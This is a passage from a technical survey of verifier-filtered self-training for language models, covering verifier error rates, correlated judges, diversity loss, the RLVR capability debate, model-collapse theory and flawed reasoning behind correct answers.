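The rates depend first on the verifier's configuration. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 mathematics reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four checker configurations on the results. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of them. In that library's default configuration, 93% of the failures involved spacing or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Models don't produce these variants equally often, so the percentages are not estimates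 of m, but they do show that a checker's published error rate is of little use without its settings.

Xin also found that the false positive rate can depend on the size of the correct answer. One verifier configuration treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than about one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The average false positive rate for these off-by-one answers was 16%, but the rate for any given correct answer was either 0% or 100%.

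Errors can also cluster by problem, so the average f may not be enough to predict how much keeping one output per problem reduces the wrong share. Suppose f averages 2% on the 500 hard problems above because ten of them have a broken test suite that accepts everything, and the verifier makes no false positives on the rest. If we make 200 attempts per problem and keep every accepted output, 82% of the examples are wrong, just as if f were 2% on every problem. Keeping one output per problem reduces the wrong share to about 3%, because the ten broken problems can contribute only one example each. If f were 2% on every hard problem, keeping one output per problem would leave the wrong share of the examples from those problems at 82%.

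False negatives also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight samples for the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation. A checker with an m of 14% may therefore reject every correct solution to some problems instead of a few solutions to each.

### Checking the same output more than once

Requiring each output to pass several checks can lower the false positive rate, but usually by less than it would if the checks' errors were independent. If each check accepts 30% of wrong outputs and the errors are independent, two checks let through 9% and three let through 2.7%. But running a deterministic checker twice gives the same result twice, and different language models tend to accept the same wrong answers.

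*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models each wrong output as having its own probability α of passing any one check. The false positive rate after k checks is then the average of αᵏ, which is larger than the kth power of the average α. This is because each check removes mainly the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors that remain are the ones most likely to pass the next check.

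In one theoretical example, half of the outputs are correct and always pass, and a single check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If errors are independent, only 0.24% of the outputs that pass five checks are wrong. If two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 4.7%, about twenty times as much. If some wrong outputs pass every time, no number of checks will remove them. These results are theoretical and were tested on simulated data, but real judges' errors also tend to be correlated.

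Iyengar studied 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them got past at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and also accepted more of the correct ones. Majority voting reinforces the verdict most judges already give, so it helps only where most of them reject the wrong answers. A check based on different evidence, such as running the code, is more likely to catch errors a judge misses than a second verdict from a similar model.

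### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without the answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model. The pattern held for nearly all the judges and in the other two subject areas. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to spot. When a strong model goes wrong, it tends to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

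In a training loop, a rising solve rate therefore doesn't guarantee a cleaner accepted set. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 32% of wrong ones (f = 32%). If the model's solve rate is 30%, then 43% of the accepted set is wrong. If f rises to 83%, the solve rate has to reach 53% to keep that share the same. Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not successive rounds of one model, so f could shift less within a loop. But a developer who measures f only before the first round has no evidence that it stays the same in later rounds.

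Difficulty raises the other error rate, m. The judges were less likely to recognise a correct solution to a hard problem, partly because they tended to solve the problem themselves for comparison and get it wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, who cite the same work, false negatives were 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Hard problems therefore have a low solve rate and a high m, both of which increase the wrong share.

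The two studies of unit tests appear to conflict about strong models because they measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, counted as the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar measures f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and finds that it rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, and both results can be true. If a weak model solved 10% of tasks with an f of 1.5%, 12% of its accepted programs would be wrong. If a strong model solved 90% with an f of 31%, only 3% would be wrong, because it would write far fewer wrong programs, even though each would be about twenty times as likely to pass.

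Some verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Iyengar tested 19 of these verifiers on answers from Llama 3.1 70B and the weaker 8B version. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to nine, about what chance would produce. A developer using a scoring verifier can therefore undo much of the increase in accepted wrong answers by resetting the threshold each round on fresh outputs with known answers, but a test suite has no threshold to reset.

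### Verifiers that learn what to accept

A learned verifier is a model trained to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. It is useful when nobody has written a specification, but its error rates depend on its training examples and can change when the outputs stop resembling them.

Arora and Kambhampati (2023), in *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, built an early verifier for Blocksworld. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to propose an action and the resulting state, and then fine-tuned that model again to judge whether an action was allowed in a given state. The correct examples came from valid action sequences. They made the wrong examples by pairing each state with an action drawn at random from the same data, which usually would not be allowed in that state.

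On 200 test problems with up to 25 attempts each, the generator alone reached the goal with a valid plan on 37.5% and proposed a plan with an illegal action on 52.5%. With the learned verifier checking every step, the first figure rose to 65.5% and the second fell to 5%. About 10 of the 141 plans the verifier accepted, or 7%, were therefore invalid, and a PDDL validator would have rejected all of them.

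Some of the remaining errors may come from using random actions as wrong examples. A random action is often an obvious mistake, whereas a trained generator's illegal actions are more likely to be nearly right. Checking each step separately also compounds false negatives. If a learned verifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each legal action, a valid plan of 40 actions passes only 67% of the time, so the filtered dataset would favour short plans.

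More recent learned verifiers usually compare an answer with a key, which is easier than judging it without one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested several on outputs that a rule-based checker had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. One trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 86% of the correct outputs, and 90% of the outputs it accepted were correct. These figures imply an f of about 2% and an m of about 14% on those outputs. General-purpose models of up to 7 billion parameters accepted only about half of the correct outputs.

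Such a model can recheck whatever the rule-based checker rejects. In tests with an untrained judge, the combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of what it accepted was right. On hard problems, the extra correct answers may not justify the extra wrong ones. Suppose the rules have an f of 0.1% and an m of 14%, and the second model has an f of 2% and an m of 14% on what they reject. Together they miss only 2% of correct answers but accept 2.1% of wrong ones. At a solve rate of 50%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.1% to 2%, which may be acceptable given the extra data. At a solve rate of 5%, it rises from 2% to 29%. A developer could use the second model only on problems where the rules alone accept a good share of the outputs.

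A language model can also write the verifier as an ordinary program, which people can then read and test. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program for each theorem to check whether a proposed counterexample worked. One of the researchers independently judged 177 proposals from the trained models. Of the 101 that the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 that they had rejected, 74 were invalid. The paper reports a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but this is again the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. If the sample had the same mix as the models' proposals in general, f, the share of invalid proposals that were accepted, would be 2 in 76, or 2.6%, though two errors are too few for a precise estimate. More than half of the sampled proposals were valid. On theorems where only 5% were valid, the same error rates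 would leave about a third of the accepted counterexamples wrong.

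## What repeated filtering does to the range of problems and solutions

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes changes what the model learns. It accepts many outputs for some problems and none for others, so the model trains on a different mix of problems and solutions from the one it attempted.

### The distribution of accepted outputs

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y for problem x, and let p(x) be the solve rate on x. With a perfect verifier, the accepted outputs for x follow the distribution

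q(y | x) = π(y | x) / p(x) if y is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The accepted outputs follow the model's own distribution, restricted to correct outputs and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model solves a problem with plan A 8% of the time and with plan B 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. The solve rate is 10%, and on average the accepted set is 80% plan A and 20% plan B. The filter removes the failures but leaves the ratio of A to B at 4 to 1.

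The filter can only select plans that the model has sampled, so a plan with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a plan exactly zero probability, but a sufficiently unlikely plan never appears in practice. If a model picks the right action 70% of the time at each step, it produces a particular 40-action plan about once in 1.6 million attempts.

Easy problems also dominate the accepted set. If the model generates 100 samples per problem, a problem it solves in 90% of samples contributes about 90 accepted outputs, while one it solves in 1% contributes about one. Still harder problems can drop out of the set. If the model solves a problem in only 0.1% of samples, it needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success.

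The formula describes the training data, not the retrained model. A neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on solved problems can raise the solve rate on unsolved ones. Corrêa and colleagues expected this effect in their loop, where a model that could solve Sokoban with one box would learn from those solutions to handle two boxes, then three. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's valid plans had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. But each generation made only one attempt per task, so the original model might have solved some of the longer tasks with more attempts.

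### How correct solutions disappear

On average, a perfect filter preserves the ratio between two correct solutions, but any one sample can miss the rarer one. If a solution makes up 1% of the accepted distribution, a set of 50 accepted outputs will omit it about 60% of the time. The retrained model will then probably produce it less often, which makes the next round more likely to omit it too.

A simple calculation shows how quickly solutions can lose variety if each problem is treated separately and the retrained model exactly copies the mix of solutions in its training data. Let D be the probability that two correct outputs for the same problem differ, and let N be the number of accepted outputs for that problem in each round. Two outputs of the retrained model copy the same training example with probability 1/N, and otherwise copy two examples that the previous model produced independently,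 so each round multiplies D by 1 − 1/N on average. After 15 rounds, 93% of the original D remains if N is 200, but only 21% if N is 10. If N is 1, all variety disappears in the first round. This calculation probably overstates the loss in a real network, which can carry a solution over from one problem to another.

Choosing among the correct outputs narrows their range further. Yi and colleagues cite an analysis by Ferbach and colleagues in which selection by a graded score eventually concentrates the model on the highest-scoring outputs. Keeping only the shortest plan is meant to have this effect, but it also removes longer plans that might be useful when the shortest route is blocked.

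Yi and colleagues' own experiment with handwritten digits also shows some narrowing. In each round, they kept the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic, because a single ranking across all digits would have let the easiest ones dominate. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. The best filtered model scored 21.17 after 40 rounds, while the same kind of model trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. They attribute the remaining gap partly to the 500 images they started with and partly to the verifier, which rejected a disproportionate share of the kinds of image harder to generate.

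### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether training on a verifier's verdicts gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from RLVR, which uses the verdict as a reward. The question also applies to filtering, because both methods train the model on its own correct samples.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its samples. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@100 is almost 100%. If training raises the solve rate to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 54% but pass@100 falls to 60%.

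*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

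Lucky guesses probably do not explain the difference between the two models, although a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test. The trained model's sampling was less random, but raising its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original model's recovered only part of the difference.

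Several later studies found that training can extend what a model solves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes mixed results from ProRL, a 2025 recipe that trains for longer and on more varied tasks. The range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. *KARL* (2026) trained agents for knowledge tasks and found that the best score among k attempts rose across the whole range of k. After a round of training, the model could solve some prompts it had failed before.

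*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the opposite for a more standard recipe. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems, while the trained model solved 19 and none of the ten that the original had failed. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run. They acknowledge that 30 problems are few and that they did not test the ProRL recipe. In another November 2026 paper, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, the researchers examined the model's internals and concluded that training had changed its final output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

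Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a problem the model "cannot" solve. A model with a 1% solve rate on a problem fails 64 times in a row about half the time, so it may already have been able to solve a problem that it first solves after training. Newly solved prompts are therefore weaker evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve, though a model that does better at every practical number of attempts is still more useful.

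There is more agreement about the mechanism. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR has no successful reasoning to reinforce when none of the samples for a problem are correct, and argues that such problems need some external structure before reward can help. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes this to combining it with search, interaction or new information. On either account, a loop that only samples and filters should mostly make a model more reliable at what it can already do.

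The experiments by Yue and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit for much larger or longer training runs. A developer can find out whether a particular loop has narrowed the range of problems a model can solve by measuring pass@k at small and large k before and after training. SiGPlan's planners showed no clear loss in most domains with a thousand samples per problem, despite 15 rounds of selection for short plans.

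### Keeping hard problems and rare solutions

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of accepted outputs per problem. In the earlier example with 100 samples each, a cap of one reduces the easy problem's advantage from 90 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, because the hard problem yields at least one success 63% of the time. But it also leaves only one solution per problem, which is the worst case in the calculation of D. A cap of four different solutions keeps more variety but gives the easy problem an advantage of about 4 to 1.

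Another option is to keep sampling each problem until it has a fixed number of accepted outputs. Four successes take about 4 attempts at a solve rate of 0.9, 400 at 0.01 and 4,000 at 0.001. With those extra attempts, an imperfect verifier also accepts more wrong outputs on the hard problems. More sampling may not be enough to prevent narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one at large k.

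Search can find solutions that the model would almost never produce in a single sample. Gieselmann and colleagues search a graph built from sampled plans, which lets them find new plans, but only ones made of actions that appeared in some valid sample. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) removes this restriction. Its system, GSP, trains a network to estimate how good each action is in each state, and the weighted A* search algorithm uses these estimates to choose which action to explore next. The search stops when it reaches a goal or uses up its budget, and the network then trains on what the search found. A poor estimate can delay a useful action but doesn't exclude it, because the search can return to it later, so one unlikely step in the 40-action example no longer makes the whole attempt fail.

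Solutions can also come from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared an original model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The trained version had a higher pass@k at every k tested, which suggests that it had learned ways of solving problems that the original lacked. A verifier can check the stronger model's solutions too, but training on them is no longer pure self-training.

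### A planner that failed outside its training domains

None of these remedies guarantees that a model will cope with a new kind of problem. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ten planning domains and tested it on two others. The model read the PDDL domain and problem files and wrote a plan. For training and validation, the team generated 4,000 problems per domain, solved them with a conventional planner called Probe and checked every plan with VAL. The training plans were all valid, though the model had not generated them itself.

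After three passes through the data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the ten domains. It solved none of the 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, the two domains it had not trained on.

The team then tried three variations. In one, it replaced the names of actions, objects and facts with arbitrary symbols, using different symbols for each problem. In another, it removed the time stamps and brackets from the plans. In the last, it took a model trained for one pass on these compact plans and trained it further, using VAL's results as the reward. The model sampled three plans for each problem. A plan scored 1 if it reached the goal, 0.1 if it was executable but missed the goal, 0 if it had a syntax error, and −0.1 if it broke a precondition.

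The results, as percentages of problems with a valid plan, were:

| Domain | Standard training | Arbitrary symbols | Compact plans | VAL's verdict as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
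| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| **Average** | **82.9** | **71.4** | **72.2** | **78.1** |
| Rover (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Briefcase (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half a pass of reward training raised the share of valid plans in the domains it covered from 51.9% to 80.1%, and the share later settled at 78.1%. None of this improvement carried over to the new domains. The plans there had correct syntax and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The model had apparently learned to follow a domain's rules but not to work towards an unfamiliar goal.

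Belcamino and colleagues interpret the drops in the middle columns as reliance on surface patterns, since neither change affects which plans are valid. The averages support this, but the results for single domains come from one run each and are less reliable. With standard training, the Blocksworld score was 96% after one pass, 50% after two and 90% after three, so the 4% for compact plans may partly reflect when training stopped.

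The zeros don't show what a few hundred varied samples would have found, because the model wrote only one plan per problem, with almost no randomness. The reward training also used only the ten original domains. Running it in Rover might have taught the model something, but only if the model sometimes produced a valid plan there. Before any training, Corrêa and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model, which reasons before answering, solved about 4% of problems in what appears to be the same domain. The zeros are strong evidence about a small model trained on ten domains to write plans directly. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that larger models and more varied domains may be needed for planning skill to transfer.

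### Model collapse and the theory of verified data

With an imperfect verifier, repeated training can also lower the quality of the outputs. *Beyond Model Collapse* uses the term "model collapse" to mean that a model trained on synthetic data does worse than the model that generated the data, while Yi and colleagues use it to mean that the error after many rounds is higher than it was at the start. A filter can remove mistakes from the data, but it can't restore rare outputs that earlier samples missed.

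*Beyond Model Collapse* contains a theorem about when filtering is good enough. A generator labels points as belonging to one of two classes, an imperfect verifier discards some of the labelled points, and a simple linear classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfectly accurate if

p(1 − m) > (1 − p)f,

where p is the share of labels that were correct before filtering, and f and m are again the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. If the inequality is reversed, the classifier gets every point wrong. The condition means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Without a filter, the generator must be right more than half the time. With the filter from the earlier example (f = 2%, m = 10%), just over 2% of the time is enough.

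The result is so extreme because the classifier always outputs the more likely of two labels, so only the majority label matters. If 45% of a language model's training examples are wrong, the theorem's condition holds, but a model that samples its answers and reproduces its data faithfully will still be wrong about 45% of the time. The theorem also covers only one round, and its sharp threshold disappears when data is limited. In one of the paper's simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 examples worked better than training on more.

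The team also tested the idea on a small transformer that estimates the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). The model's first choice was within 1% of the correct answer for about 20% of matrices. When the team generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate with the highest model probability was no better than before. A verifier could therefore find many correct answers that selecting by the model's own probabilities would miss.

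A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator's original training set, still did worse than the generator. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The retrained model began to beat the generator when the verifier kept all the correct answers and roughly half the wrong ones. According to the paper, this is close to the point the theorem predicts. However, for a generator with 20% accuracy, the theorem requires a verifier that keeps fewer than a quarter of the wrong answers. The experiment therefore supports the general trend better than the exact threshold.

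A verifier also has to suit the generator. In a test on news summaries, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but selected poorly from Llama 2's output. Training on its selection worked about as well as training on a random one, whereas training on Llama 2's own selection produced a model better than the original.

For what happens over many rounds, Yi and colleagues analyse linear regression, in which a model estimates unknown coefficients from noisy data. Their verifier has its own approximate idea of the coefficients, which they call its knowledge centre, and accepts any data point close enough to what that centre predicts. Filtering makes the estimate less variable but pulls it towards the centre. If θₖ is the estimate after k rounds and c is the centre, the expected squared distance between them satisfies

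E‖θₖ − c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − c‖² + sampling noise,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, so the estimate converges to c and not to the truth. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the destination.

A simple example shows why early gains can mislead. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 10.5, the first estimate is 9, and each round halves the distance to the centre. The estimates are then 9, 9.75, 10.125, 10.31 and so on, approaching 10.5. The error falls from 1 to 0.125 in two rounds, then rises towards 0.5. If the first estimate had been 9.8, the loop would have ended with a larger error than it started with, which Yi and colleagues define as collapse. In their experiments with digits, weaker verifiers also led to an early plateau or a decline. In a plan filter, the PDDL file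 corresponds to the centre. If the file omits a precondition, more rounds may bring the model closer to the faulty rules.

This analysis assumes that a single true set of coefficients exists, which is doubtful for something like natural language. It also fixes the directions in which the synthetic data vary and keeps the same number of accepted samples in each direction, so it leaves out the imbalance between easy and hard problems that a real filter creates.

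*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* drops this assumption, but its verifier has access to the correct value and accepts any answer within a fixed tolerance of it. The mix of questions left after filtering can differ from the mix the model attempted. When the model adds little randomness to its answers, the filter mainly keeps questions on which the model was already accurate, so training improves the model less.

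Some randomness in the model's answers is therefore useful. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, the model predicts 12 plus random noise, and the verifier accepts answers between 9.5 and 10.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, practically no answer passes. With a standard deviation of 2, about 12% pass, and their average is about 10.04, so training on them removes nearly all of the error. With a standard deviation of 20, only 2% pass and most of the sampling is wasted. The paper compares this noise to a language model's sampling temperature.

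A stricter verifier is not always better. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, widening the tolerance from 0.5 to 1 raises the remaining error from about 0.04 to 0.16, but it also lets more answers through. In an experiment on predicting how similar people judge two sentences to be, an intermediate tolerance worked best of the 11 tested. When the researchers held the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a strict tolerance worked best. This suggests that stricter filtering had hurt results mainly because it left too little data.

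Over repeated rounds, the initial error can shrink very quickly if the tolerance is small compared with the noise and enough answers pass. Each round carries over a fraction of the squared error, and halving the tolerance makes the proven bound on that fraction sixteen times smaller. If the tolerance is large compared with the noise, the error shrinks slowly. In both cases, some error from finite sampling remains. These results apply when retraining updates all the model's coefficients. If it updates only some of them, errors in the others can persist and affect which answers pass.

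Of the two regression analyses, the one by Yi and colleagues allows a biased verifier but keeps coverage even, while the later one allows uneven coverage but assumes an unbiased verifier. A language model that trains on its own filtered outputs may face both problems at once, and neither theorem covers that case. Corrêa and colleagues' loop improved over five generations, but they consider it still unknown whether filtering fully prevents collapse or only delays it.

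## Faults inside outputs that pass the check

A verifier usually checks one part of an output, but training uses all of it. In the planning loop of Corrêa and colleagues, for example, VAL checks only the plan, so mistakes in the preceding reasoning enter the training data whenever the plan is valid.

Two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a bus has 30 passengers, then five get off and five get on. A model writes that five getting off makes 35, and that five getting on brings the number back to 30. Both steps are backwards, but the answer matches the key, so the filter keeps the trace. A model that learns these steps will get other problems wrong. If eight people get off and five get on, it will answer 33 instead of 27.

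### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Zelikman and colleagues described this problem when they introduced STaR in 2022. In their addition problems, a mistake in the working nearly always led to a wrong sum, so checking the sum also screened the working. Checking the answer gave much less protection on their common-sense questions, which had five options each, because a random guess is right a fifth of the time. If a model reasons its way to the right answer on half of such questions and guesses on the rest, a sixth of its accepted traces are lucky guesses, and the share rises to a third if each question has only two options.

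The paper's appendix lists examples of bad reasoning with correct answers. In one, the question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. In other examples, it restated the question with the answer filled in or gave no reason at all.

Sampling at a higher temperature made this worse, because an answer key lets more lucky guesses through as the reasoning becomes more random. In the addition task, the written working became meaningless, and the model stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

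Their loop still seems to have improved the reasoning overall. They showed 20 people explanations from before and after training, for questions the model answered correctly both times. The participants ranked the explanations by how well they justified the answer, and were 30% more likely to rank the later one higher (p = 0.039). A persuasive explanation can still contain an invalid step, though.

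### How often accepted reasoning is flawed

Models often reach correct answers to hard problems through flawed reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models trained with rewards for correct final answers attempted 146 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They answered 117 correctly, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers. The share varied with the source of the problems, and in one group none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning.

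Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. The instructions for a model judge in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) list skipped steps alongside logical errors, arithmetic errors and random guessing, so a solution that leaves out an obvious line fails along with a false one. *Right Is Not Enough* also counts incomplete reasoning against a model, so we can't conclude that half of the correct answers rested on false statements.

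Gupta and Joshi point out that a trace that reaches a correct answer through flawed steps is a false positive if the filter is meant to select valid reasoning, but not if it is meant to select only correct answers. The same accepted set can therefore be 99% right when judged by its answers and half wrong when judged by its reasoning.

Many of the errors may not affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a long reasoning trace depend on which others. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model never used them. Another 6.0% were connected to it, but the answer was still right. The remaining 14.4% led to a wrong answer, so checking the answer can't detect about six in seven of the errors. An unused error is probably less harmful to train on than one the answer relies on, but the model still learns to write it.

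An answer check also discards good reasoning, because one error in the last line of a long solution is enough to reject the whole trace. *Shape of Thought* (2025) argues that traces with wrong final answers contain many correct steps, from which a model can learn general patterns.

A related problem is reasoning that doesn't support the answer at all. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) checks for this by giving a second model the question and the reasoning and asking it to predict the answer. If the second model can't, the reasoning probably left out something needed to reach the answer.

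### Checking every step

One remedy is to make the model write its reasoning in a form that a program can check. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) does this for planning with a method called PDDL-Instruct. The model writes the current state, the next action and the resulting state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns from correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why each action is or isn't allowed. In the second, it writes its own plans with all the intermediate states, and VAL checks each action. The feedback marks each action as valid or invalid, and in one version also gives the reason, such as a missing precondition. The model trains on this feedback and tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

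VAL works out the states from the actions, so the model's own state descriptions need a separate check. Verma and colleagues compute the correct next state and count the atoms that appear in either that state or the model's description, but not both. In the earlier three-block example, unstacking A from B leaves A in the hand and B clear. If the model's description adds that the hand is empty and omits that B is clear, the count is 2. The model could still put A down and pick up B next, and an ordinary plan check would accept the result. Training on the count penalises the wrong description even when the plan is valid.

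These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, as percentages of 100 test problems per domain:

| Domain | Before training | First phase only | Both phases, valid/invalid feedback | Both phases, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 89 | 94 |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 1 | 32 | 49 | 64 |
| Logistics | 11 | 23 | 72 | 79 |

GPT-4 improved by similar amounts, from 35% to 91% in Blocksworld and from 6% to 78% in Logistics. The model received no feedback during these tests. Detailed feedback did better in every row, although with 100 problems a gap of five or seven points could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of checking steps, because both kinds of feedback come from step checks. The scores count valid plans, so they don't measure how often the model's written states were correct.

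PDDL-Instruct also keeps the invalid plans and trains the model on them with their verdicts attached, so the model gets information that a pure filter would discard.

Training took a modest 30 hours on two graphics cards. A bigger drawback is that the traces become much longer, since the model has to write out every state. The method also handles only simple PDDL, without durations or conditional effects, and doesn't optimize for short plans.

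Even here, some text goes unchecked. Verma and colleagues print a sample response from the first phase, for a problem in which three blocks start on the table and the goal is A on B on C. The response rightly rejects a plan that stacks blocks without picking them up. As a correction, it recommends picking up A, stacking it on B, picking up B, and stacking B on C. But by the third action A is on top of B, so B can't be picked up. VAL would reject this sequence, but it doesn't check the explanation in which the sequence appears.

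Most subjects have no transition model for reasoning steps. The usual substitute is a process reward model, trained to score each step of a solution. Its scores can depend on wording. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 43% of the reward a model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. Gupta and Joshi also report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of judgements on individual steps, are wrong.

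Rewarding steps can encourage a model to write more of them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares rewarding steps with rewarding answers in small models. Solutions differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps when only steps were rewarded, and 3.6 when only answers were. A mixture weighted 90% towards steps produced the highest share of valid reasoning traces, but that share was only 60%. The test had 45 questions, so the true figure could easily be 14 points higher or lower.

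### Training on the checked part alone

The other remedy is to delete the reasoning and train only on the part of the output that the verifier checked. For a planner, that means training on pairs of problems and valid plans, as in SiGPlan. This takes almost no extra work and keeps faulty explanations out of the data.

The drawback is that the model no longer learns to reason from its successes. The STaR experiments give some idea of how much this can matter. The same six-billion-parameter model scored 60.0% on common-sense questions when Zelikman and colleagues trained it on answers alone, and 68.8% when they trained it on its own accepted reasoning without using hints. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 5.8% and 10.1%. The answer-only model did worse even though it trained on every question in the set, while the other trained only on those it could solve. Training on the reasoning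 therefore helped, although nobody had checked it and some of it was bad.

That model was old and weak, and the harm depends on the task. Salas's planner, fine-tuned on 24 plans with the reasoning removed, solved more problems than the original model did with reasoning. Blocksworld plans with five or six blocks are short enough for a model to write directly. Longer problems may need reasoning that the fine-tuned model can no longer produce reliably.

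A compromise is to keep the reasoning in the training example but calculate the model's errors only on the answer. The model is then not directly trained to write the reasoning, but it still learns to draw correct answers from faulty working, as in the bus example. If it reasons before answering new problems, that reasoning is as unreliable as before.

### Traits that a content filter cannot see

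Even with every unchecked word removed, the output still reflects choices the model made that the check doesn't determine. If a valid plan can move either block A or block B first, a validator accepts both orders. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a model's habits can pass to another model through choices that look just as arbitrary.

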